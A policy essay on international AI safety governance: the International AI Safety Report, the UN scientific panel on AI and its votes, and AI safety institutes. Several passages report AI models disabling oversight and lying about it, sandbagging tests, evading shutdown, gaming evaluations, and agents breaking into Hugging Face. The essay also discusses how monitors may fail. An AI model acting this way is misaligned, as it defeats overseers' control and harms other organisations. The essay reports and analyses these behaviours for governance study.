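The best argument for restrictions is that an American university cannot control how a foreign partner's employer uses the skills the partner gains. A student who learns to test AI systems in a civilian laboratory may later work for a military one, bringing knowledge that the published paper leaves out. Accusations of AI theft have also made US officials more suspicious, and a broad rule is easier to enforce than project-by-project decisions.

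Former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks between the two governments would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials would presumably learn the same about the United States, so this argument is strongest where one side knows much less than the other. In Sheehan's more balanced version, leaders on each side who have no information will assume that the other is neglecting safety in order to win, and even a conversation without trust can show whether the other side understands a risk.

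The evidence that security restrictions hinder research consists largely of researchers' own accounts. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at an American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Visa limits probably contributed to these difficulties, as did the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Joint papers also fell after 2019, but the fall coincided with the pandemic, which kept scientists at home regardless of security policy. Evidence that the restrictions have prevented serious harm is no easier to find, partly because governments keep such cases secret.

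The rules are also poorly matched to the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe, because most of the rules depend on a scientist's employer, while the danger depends largely on the research subject. An employer-based ban can block a harmless project on counting computing power because one partner works at a listed university, yet allow a much riskier study of how to draw out a model's hidden abilities if the partner's university is unlisted. Officials could reduce the mismatch by approving projects individually, as the National Science Foundation did until July, but they would need technical staff who could judge each proposal.

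## The International AI Safety Report

Scientists who review published research avoid most of these restrictions because they share only what a rival could already read. The International AI Safety Report is a review of this kind, in which researchers from the United States, China and many other countries summarise the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. Governments may comment on the drafts but cannot change them. This arrangement faced its first serious test in February 2026, when the US government declined to back the finished text.

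### Five publications in two years

At the AI Safety Summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, thirty countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier models, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. Six months later, 75 experts had finished an interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in time for the next summit, in Seoul.

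The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and came out in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. It was already slightly out of date, because writing had ended on 5 December and OpenAI had since released early test results for a model called o3. The results included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note warning readers that AI had gained abilities since the writing ended.

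By the autumn of 2025, one report a year seemed too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They published a short update on capabilities and risks in October, and another on safeguards and risk management followed in November (Bengio's *Second Key Update*).

The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi. It covers research published before December 2025. The UK government has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. It has also said where future reports will appear, but not when the next one will.

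### Who controls the text

The basic rules come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Together with the lists of contributors, they show how the work is divided:

| Role | Who chooses them | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | British government | Final decision on scope, writers and wording |
| Writers | Chair, advised by the secretariat | Draft the text |
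| Senior advisers | Chair | Comment on drafts |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Participating governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD | Comment on drafts and may record a dissent |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal | Collects the panel's comments and coordinates edits |

In the foreword to the January 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that he valued the British government's agreement to give the scientists "complete independence". The 2026 edition states that the writers jointly had full discretion over its content. Under the 2024 rules, however, Bengio has the final say as chair, so the writers are less independent of him than of governments.

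The UK government said that the IPCC and similar bodies inspired its principles, but it left out the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Governments instead get a seat on the advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list for July 2025 shows that around half the national nominees held government posts. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan nominated a senior Sony executive.

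The secretariat has less formal power than the chair but works more closely on the text than the panel does. It advises Bengio on whom to recruit. For the January 2025 edition, eight of its ten members came from the British institute and two from Mila. A year later, nine came from the institute and five from Mila.

The report lists decisions that governments face but makes no policy recommendations. On loss of control, for example, Bengio and colleagues ask whether there should be rules on the access and permissions that AI systems receive, but they don't answer the question. The lack of recommendations probably made it easier for 30 governments to take part, because none of them had to accept a particular law.

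### Dissent and company comments

When panel members cannot agree, Bengio decides. A member who still objects to the near-final draft may have the objection printed. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so in the interim edition. He found the tone excessively negative and feared that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted future editions to assess AI's effects on education, democracy and the spread of information, and called the neglect of human-rights assessments a significant omission.

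The contents pages of the two full editions list no section for dissents. Panel members may have been satisfied, or they may have settled their objections in private.

The report describes wider disagreements among researchers in its chapters, usually by attributing one view to "some experts" and another to "others." This is fair to both sides, but readers often cannot tell whether "some" means a twentieth of the field or half of it.

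At first Bengio accepted no comments from companies, to avoid conflicts of interest, although the Sony executive was already on the panel. He then invited companies to contribute because they do much of the relevant research. Fourteen reviewed the January 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI for the first time but not Zhipu.

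The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists none of its writers as employees of a frontier developer. Most of them work at universities or non-profits, though the list does not show who funds their research.

Companies probably have more influence through the evidence the report cites than through their comments. The reference list puts an asterisk beside anything an AI company published and any preprint with at least half of its authors at AI companies. Several studies on whether models deceive their developers have an asterisk. The report could hardly leave this research out, because developers have the best access to their own newest models.

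### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this would require a system to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as permission to run programs on a cloud computing service.

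Laboratory evidence of the first condition had grown. In one study, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. During one such test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, and considered doing badly on purpose.

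The second condition does not require anyone to build a malicious system. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

But the models of late 2025 still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, which would make it hard for them to copy themselves. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. Some experts thought human extinction was a plausible outcome, while others expected monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

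An incident in the summer of 2026 soon tested this conclusion. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bengio co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In a statement for the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. These are essentially the three conditions from February.

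Under the February definition, loss of control requires control to be nearly impossible to regain, so the breach would not count because humans halted it. The UN panel's broader definition does not have this requirement, so the two assessments contradict each other less than they seem to. Still, the breach would probably have surprised a minister who had relied on the February edition.

### How far the safeguards could be trusted

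The 2026 edition describes safeguards that were improving but could all fail. Developers collect attacks that make a model misbehave and train it to resist them, but attackers keep finding new ones. One project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Filters that block harmful requests and answers work well against accidents, but less well against people trying to defeat them.

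Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This often reveals misleading behaviour, but Bengio and colleagues warn that training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to mislead. Pre-release tests had also become less reliable, because models more often recognised them as tests.

The edition's main answer is to combine several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. This works best when the safeguards fail for different reasons. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also learn to recognise a monitor, in which case testing and monitoring could fail together.

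### The United States withholds its name

The US Commerce Department had a nominee on the advisory panel for the interim and January 2025 editions. In July 2025 the British list still named a lawyer from the department. In November the *Second Key Update* still described a panel from 30 countries. The February 2026 edition lists 29, and the United States is the only country from the previous year's list that no longer appears.

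Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a reporter's questions. The US absence is easy to miss because the 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is still true if one counts the UN, the EU and the OECD. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), on Bengio's website, gives the number of countries as 29.

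The decision did not stop publication, because governments have no vote on the text under the rules. There is also no sign that it changed any findings. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write the report, and the leading American developers still reviewed the draft. At the IPCC, an American objection could have delayed or changed the summary.

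The report lost some authority in Washington. Governments could always back it without agreeing with every finding, since each edition carries a disclaimer separating the text from the views of its government supporters. But US officials who dislike a finding no longer have to explain why their own nominee advised on it. They could also find the report easier to dismiss as foreign because China's nominee is still on the panel.

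The reason is unknown. The US government may have objected to the content, or may have been avoiding international commitments in general. Four weeks earlier, it had begun to withdraw from the IPCC and other international bodies. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also opposed letting international bodies create frameworks for governing AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

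That policy only partly explains the refusal, because the report sets no standards and recommends no laws. The administration also seems to have stayed on the panel for months after publishing the plan, and it commented on drafts. If it objected to the content, it could have had a dissent printed, as Ireland did in 2024, and readers would know what the objection was. Without access to the American comments, outsiders also cannot check whether the writers changed anything to try to keep Washington's support.

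### How much rests on Britain and Bengio

Britain chose the report's chair, wrote the first rules, supplies most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) criticised Britain for setting the procedures unilaterally. The British government later said that the chair and the panel had agreed on them. Both accounts could be true if the panel accepted rules that Britain had already drafted.

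Governments and industry both commented on drafts, and the writers accepted some of what reviewers told them, so the British government goes too far when it says that neither had any influence over the content. It would be more defensible to say that neither could overrule the writers. There is no public evidence that Britain tried to, but the scientists' independence depends on its promise rather than on a treaty. A later British government could end the project by withdrawing the staff.

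Choosing the report's subjects would be one of the less visible ways for a host to influence it. For 2026 Bengio narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. He had two sound reasons. Evidence on emerging risks is the most uncertain, and other bodies, including the UN panel, could cover the rest. But the new scope is also close to the work of the British institute that houses the secretariat, and it moved the report further from the broader treatment of society and rights that Ireland had requested.

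Bengio's views are another concern. He has warned since the launch of ChatGPT that AI could threaten humanity's existence, a claim that fellow AI pioneer Yann LeCun dismisses as nonsense. A chair who picks the writers and settles their disputes could tilt the report toward his views without breaking any rules. The 2026 edition shows little sign of this on loss of control, where its conclusion about current systems is not alarmist. Its contributors also include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who argue that AI is better understood as a normal technology than as an emerging superintelligence.

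The passage on possible remedies raises a more specific conflict of interest. It describes research on AI systems that make predictions but have no goals of their own, and suggests that they could help oversee less trustworthy systems. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing such systems. The edition lists LawZero among his affiliations, but the passage does not mention the connection.

Britain's guest list for the Bletchley summit also determined which countries could nominate panel members. Only three countries on the 2026 panel, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are in Africa. The senior advisers include academics in Brazil and Chile, but none of the listed writers is at an institution in Africa, Latin America or India.

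This may have affected the choice of subjects. After the interim edition, Bengio wanted to say more about the "AI divide" between countries. The January 2025 edition had a section on the divide in AI research, but the 2026 edition has no such section. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that fair access to data and computing power was essential to countries like India.

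### The Carnegie proposal for two reports

Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper after a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Some of them, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, had worked on the interim edition. The group called it the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks, but argued that no single body could do everything governments needed.

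Their argument rests on several conflicts between aims. Including more countries makes a report more widely acceptable, but slows the work and gives governments more to disagree about. Many countries care as much about benefiting from AI as about its dangers, yet a report that covers both may say too little about the most serious risks. Relying on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high but excludes much of the latest evidence, some of which companies keep secret.

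They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a report on a wide range of AI issues every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would lead a yearly report on only the risks of advanced AI. The two bodies could share advisers and observe each other's meetings, but too close a connection might slow the scientists down or make the UN process less inclusive.

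The second report would need a permanent host, and all three candidates had drawbacks. The network of national AI safety institutes was the obvious successor to Britain but had an uncertain future. The OECD had done similar work but had a limited membership. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation, raised fewer political concerns but had weaker funding.

Under the plan, only one of the reports would need political approval, so a dispute between governments could not hold up the other. But a government could also cite whichever report suited it, and point to the slower one as a reason to wait. Pouget and colleagues acknowledged that the IPCC had become more politicised and that later attempts to copy it had been less successful.

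The UN instead chose a panel of independent experts whose texts do not need governments' approval. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientific UN process, because it could dilute the treatment of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. There are now two assessments led by scientists and none that governments must approve. Bengio has a leading role in both, which should make them easy to coordinate, but an attack on his reputation like the one on Ben Santer could now damage both.

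## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

No single government can close the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whereas Britain could end the International AI Safety Report by withdrawing its staff. The panel's mandate comes from the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. When the United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, it was outvoted. But a majority of governments could also change the panel's terms, and their first planned opportunity to do so is in 2027.

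### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, created the panel on 26 August 2025. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where the panel presents its report to governments, companies and other groups. Governments adopted the resolution by consensus, and no country, including the United States, forced a vote.

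| Subject | What the resolution requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts, in a personal capacity, for three years | How to remove or replace one |
| Selection | The UN Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints | How much weight governments' nominations carry |
| Limits | At most two members of one nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees | How many may come from one industry |
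| Interests | Disclosure of financial, professional and personal interests, before and after appointment | What a member with a conflict must do |
| Scope | Non-military AI only | How to treat systems with both civilian and military uses |
| Output | One annual report, which may include thematic briefs, relevant to policy but not prescriptive | Who reviews drafts and how members settle disagreements |
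| Money | Staff support within existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions that donors or the UN must make public | How much one donor may give |
| Future | Possible reconsideration at a UN review in 2027 | What happens if governments reach no decision |

The Secretary-General has the most power over membership. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. António Guterres and his staff chose about one applicant in 65. Governments could nominate people, but individuals could also apply directly, which made it harder for a ministry to fill a seat with its own candidate. This safeguard depends on who the Secretary-General is, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a candidate for that post.

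The limit of two members per nationality prevents any country from dominating the panel by numbers. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. The United States and China therefore supply a tenth of the panel, although they own about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Eight members are from African countries, though they may work elsewhere. This spread should improve the panel's standing with governments of the many countries that have no AI industry, but it leaves fewer seats for people who have worked on frontier models.

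The financial clause works against one of the panel's aims. The resolution provides no new UN money, so the panel has to share existing staff and look for donors. The resolution explicitly encourages the private sector to contribute, so an AI company could help pay for a panel that assesses its products. Publishing the contributions would let outsiders see this, but would not prevent the panel from becoming dependent on one donor.

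Leaving out military AI probably made agreement easier, since it removed the subject on which rival governments trust each other least. But it leaves a serious gap for AI control, because armed forces may run some of the systems whose failure would do the most harm. An agent that can break into computers is useful to both criminals and armies, yet the panel may study it as a civilian product but not as a weapon.

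In 2027, governments will review the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on digital policy, and may decide whether to continue the panel on its present terms. Members' appointments run until February 2029. The review may affect the panel's work before it begins, because the panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, a few months before the session in which governments could change its mandate. Members who want the panel to survive have a reason to avoid offending a large group of states in that report. There is no sign yet that anyone has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would be unlikely to know.

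### Who wanted a link to governments

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel, through which they could give it administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

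The developing countries had a reasonable case, because a government with few AI specialists has little chance of getting its questions onto a scientific agenda unless the rules give it a say. The IPCC's member governments, for example, help decide what each report covers. Richer countries could answer that the same power lets a government keep an awkward subject out. They also had less need for a formal channel, since their universities and companies employ many of the researchers whose work the panel would review.

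The final text is closer to the richer countries' position. The panel's co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but governments cannot instruct the panel or vote on its report. Oweke warns that a scientific body can become irrelevant to governments if it is completely isolated from them, and can lose credibility if they are too involved. He negotiated for one side, so his account may favour its reasoning, but he acknowledges both risks.

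Nearly all governments wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies. Oweke explains that industry funds much of AI research and so steers it towards commercial uses and away from the study of AI's effects on society. Governments therefore hoped to assemble experts who could judge the evidence without answering to a company.

Governments also distrusted the UN's own agencies. According to Oweke, these agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and some lobby governments or interpret rules in their own favour. Governments wanted UN staff to handle logistics and leave the panel's methods and reports alone. They did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to do this job, and preferred to draw on a group of UN agencies that work on AI.

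That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, under the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and cultural agencies. The United Nations says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but may give "substantive support" when the panel asks for it. That is a wider role than Oweke says governments had in mind. The panel's forty members have full-time jobs elsewhere and an annual deadline, so they are likely to ask for a lot of help, possibly including with drafting.

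### The missing rules of procedure

Oweke writes that the resolution is vague because governments could not agree on anything more detailed. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, an assembly of member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and reach decisions. The UN panel has no such assembly, so its members largely have to make their own rules.

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Britain asked them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures. The UN's account of the panel describes members' duty to disclose interests, but gives no procedure for outside review of drafts or for recusing members from a subject.

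In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that it had full discretion over what to include and that the text represents a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every detail. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". The UN does not review or approve the findings.

This is strong protection from governments and the UN, but readers learn little from it about disagreements within the panel. A member of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel can have a named objection printed. The general disclaimer in the UN panel's report could cover one member's quibble over wording or ten members' doubts about a main conclusion. Published rules would help the panel defend itself if someone accused it of changing a text improperly, as happened to Ben Santer at the IPCC.

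### 117 votes to two

In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two. Only Paraguay voted with the United States against them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

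The American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty and called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

This is wrong as a description of the panel, which cannot regulate anything and is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it is more plausible as a prediction. If Haas is right about expert communities, a shared account of AI's dangers could change what governments think they need to do about them. The resolution also asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for international AI governance. A government that wants no international rules on AI therefore has some reason to oppose the process at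 the first step.

The United States lost the vote but did not have to accept the panel's authority. But it could not remove the two Americans on the list, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. American scientists are taking part in an assessment that their government opposes, as they are at the IPCC.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee. Its delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which could be a conflict of interest. The panel's only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov. The resolution requires experts to disclose such links but does not bar them from serving. Since the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one person without withholding support from the other 39.

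The same gap in the rules applies to company employees. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and some of these companies have been accused of suppressing employees' unfavourable research. The limit on affiliation stops any one company from filling more than two seats but does not cap the industry's total. Serving in a "personal capacity" also gives members little protection from pressure by an employer that can decide whether to promote them.

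The panel has good reason to include such people, because companies do much of the most advanced research and it needs members who understand that work. Four members could not outvote the other 36, but they could still influence a group that works by broad consensus, where a few persistent objections may be enough to soften the wording. A rule that members stand aside when the panel discusses their employer's products would reduce this risk while keeping their expertise on the panel.

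China's delegate used the occasion to ask the panel to make building up countries' AI capacity a "core issue". The European Union and 15 other countries, including Ukraine, asked the members to uphold the panel's scientific independence. China's request was not an order, but it shows that governments can tell the panel what they want even without a formal channel.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to a United Nations transcript, Guterres opened the launch and the co-chairs then presented the findings by video. His presence brought the report attention but also associated it with the United Nations, whose views the report explicitly does not represent.

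The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers science, health, education, jobs, human rights, culture and children's safety as well as the dangers of advanced AI. It is much broader than the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had narrowed to emerging risks. According to the *Preliminary Report* page, the central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

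The panel said that reliable methods for controlling AI are lacking and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It reported that some systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Leading systems were also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results that would favour their continued operation. The panel also said that agents might create new risks by interacting with one another, which tests of a single agent would miss.

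These findings do not look like the work of a body that technology companies control. The panel also warned that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. Both US and Chinese officials could object to that warning. But the report mostly describes the problem in general terms, and a finding about "a small number of firms" is less damaging to a particular firm than a finding about its own model.

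Policymakers also face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. If they wait for clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act, but acting earlier means relying on weaker evidence. The panel describes this choice but, as its mandate requires, recommends neither course. Scientists can help by saying how strong the evidence is for each danger, but governments still have to decide how much risk to accept.

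The panel's definition of AI is open to criticism. It describes AI systems as machines that "broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", and adds that they infer from inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, with varying degrees of autonomy. The second part resembles the definition already agreed on by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The first part is harder to apply, because a program that follows fixed rules written by experts does not learn, yet the panel includes such "symbolic AI" in the field's history. A chatbot that only writes text also acts in a much weaker sense than an agent that can delete files.

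If governments borrow this wording for a law or an agreement, an operator could argue that it doesn't cover a harmful system. The panel may have wanted a description for general readers rather than a legal test. It defines an AI agent more clearly, and more usefully for AI control, as a computer system that can plan and act on its own to achieve goals, using the tools available to it.

Some of the panel's evidence is also weaker than its wording suggests. To show how fast people have adopted AI, the panel compares the web, which took about 15 years to reach a billion users, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million in two months. But 100 million is only a tenth of a billion, and ChatGPT could spread quickly because its users already had the internet. Adoption has been fast, and the panel also reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but a careful outside reviewer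 would probably still have questioned the comparison.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The panel's first thematic brief dealt with the summer 2026 breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. An advance, unedited version came out on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. Oweke notes that thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew the immediate lesson that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and that safeguards were improving more slowly than the systems they were meant to contain. Its more serious lesson was that today's training can produce agents that develop their own goals, break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. If so, better passwords and stricter network rules would help with today's agents but might fail against agents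 that understood the safeguards and planned around them.

People stopped the breach, but the panel did not conclude from this that people could reliably control AI agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control either, but said that uncertainty about the future was not evidence of safety. It discussed the incident separately from what more capable agents might do.

Resolution 79/325 allows analysis of existing research and informal consultation with outside experts, but the panel has no right to demand a company's records, question its staff or test its models. The panel's evidence about the incident therefore had to come from what the companies and others had published or chose to share, and from wider research on agents that pursue unintended goals. Its announcement does not mention any access to OpenAI's internal records.

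The panel's two lessons need different amounts of evidence. The agents got out of the test and into another company's systems, which is enough for an outsider to conclude that security was inadequate. It is harder to show that an agent had a goal of its own and knew it was breaking a rule. Investigators would want the complete record of what the agent did and wrote. Ideally, they would also repeat the test with different instructions to see whether the agent was pursuing a new goal or following its assigned one too literally. The panel says that researchers have observed misaligned goals elsewhere, which makes its explanation more plausible, but studies of other agents cannot establish what happened in this case.

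The brief was still valuable to governments without an AI industry, many of which would otherwise have had to rely mainly on press reports and AI companies' own accounts. A minister in Uganda or Chile could now read an assessment by a group that included a scientist from their own country. The panel produced it within months, which a body that needed governments to approve each sentence could hardly have done.

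The brief also came close to the limits of the panel's mandate by suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one company could spread across borders. That is a reasonable inference from a breach that began in one company and reached another. But at the UN, collective security is mainly the Security Council's responsibility, and the phrase gives critics in Washington an example of the overreach they had complained about. The panel was less open to this criticism when it listed practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards.

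### Guterres's call and the Russian draft

On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Neither the panel nor the Dialogue could provide such oversight under resolution 79/325, so governments would have to create a new body or expand an existing one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the idea.

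The call may make the panel's position more awkward. Its members do not work for Guterres, but he chose them, and he wants the kind of international control that the United States suspects the panel of preparing. A government that dislikes the framework could try to weaken the case for it by attacking the panel's assessment.

About a day later, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes all member states, approved a Russian draft resolution about the panel and the Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Russian outlets count 42 abstentions. EconoTimes, relying on a UN press release, dates the vote to 25 November, but the newspaper Коммерсантъ published the result in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) while it was still 24 November in New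 York.

Russia presented the draft as support for the panel. According to the legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), it was meant to let governments review the first year of the panel and the Dialogue and confirm their support. The draft also affirms the UN's central role in discussions of non-military AI and stresses technology transfer, digital sovereignty and the needs of developing countries. Парламентская газета's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and that China, India, Brazil and Egypt were among those in favour.

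Opponents gave several reasons:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This may refer to open-source AI, since Russia acknowledged complaints that earlier wording gave it too much attention.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had begun.
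- Britain said the vote itself showed that the text had no consensus.
- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, replied that his delegation had removed the most contentious passages and was not creating a parallel process. He accused Western states of using procedural excuses to delay decisions, and said the supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few countries and corporations. Cuba argued more mildly that developing countries needed a real part in creating AI and setting its rules.

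Both sides had a point. The EU could fairly object to settling priorities before the 2027 review that is supposed to discuss them. But many poorer countries had failed to get a link to the panel in 2025, and a resolution that lets governments take stock of the panel's work gives them part of what they wanted. Russia may also have seen a chance to lead a majority against the West on a popular subject, though that would not make the other 78 governments' reasons insincere.

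The General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, and there was no sign of a plenary vote by 5 December. Approval seems likely because the same states vote in the committee and the plenary.

In February the EU and its partners had welcomed the panel, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against its members. Those two were on the losing side again in November, but most of the panel's Western supporters joined them. These supporters were opposing a set of priorities and the way Russia had introduced them, so the vote does not show that 57 governments have turned against the panel. Only the United States has clearly argued that the UN should not have such a panel, and even it objected to the panel "as currently constituted", so it might accept a different version.

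Mexico voted for the draft but asked governments to respect the mandates they had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

None of the reported provisions would let governments choose the panel's members or edit its findings. The greater danger to the panel's independence comes in 2027, when a similar majority could give governments the guiding role that developing countries sought in 2025. That majority would need the votes of countries like Mexico, which so far want to keep the panel's mandate unchanged.

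## Government AI safety institutes and their dependence on companies

Government AI safety institutes mainly test models, which the UN panel has no right to do. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), Britain set up the first institute in November 2023, and ten other countries now have similar bodies. The institutes belong to their governments, so their scientists can cooperate across borders only as far as ministers allow. The institutes also need the consent of AI companies, which can usually decide what the testers see.

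### A network without China

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which became the first chair. The members wanted to agree on how to test advanced models so that the institutes could interpret one another's results.

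China had signed the declaration at Britain's Bletchley summit a year earlier, but it did not join the network. It had no institute of its own at the time, and the China AI Safety and Development Association started three months later. Security concerns would probably have kept China out anyway. At the San Francisco meeting, the United States also announced a task force in which its institute would work with the Defense Department and other agencies on national-security testing, and an institute with that role could hardly share all its methods with China.

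The members completed three joint tests by the summer of 2025:

- In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on sticking to the facts in a supplied text, and on its abilities in several languages. This was a pilot for larger exercises.
- Early in 2025 Singapore led a test of two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI systems that graded the answers were also more reliable in some languages than in others.
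- The third exercise dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The members mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so they published lessons about method and did not rank the models.

The first two exercises used only models that anyone can download, so no company could refuse access. Their subjects were fairly safe to share, and Bucknall and colleagues had named multilingual behaviour as something even rivals could test together. The ten languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, though no institute from mainland China took part. The exercises don't show that the institutes could jointly test an unreleased frontier model for the ability to evade human control. They would need the developer's permission, and each government would have to trust the others with the results.

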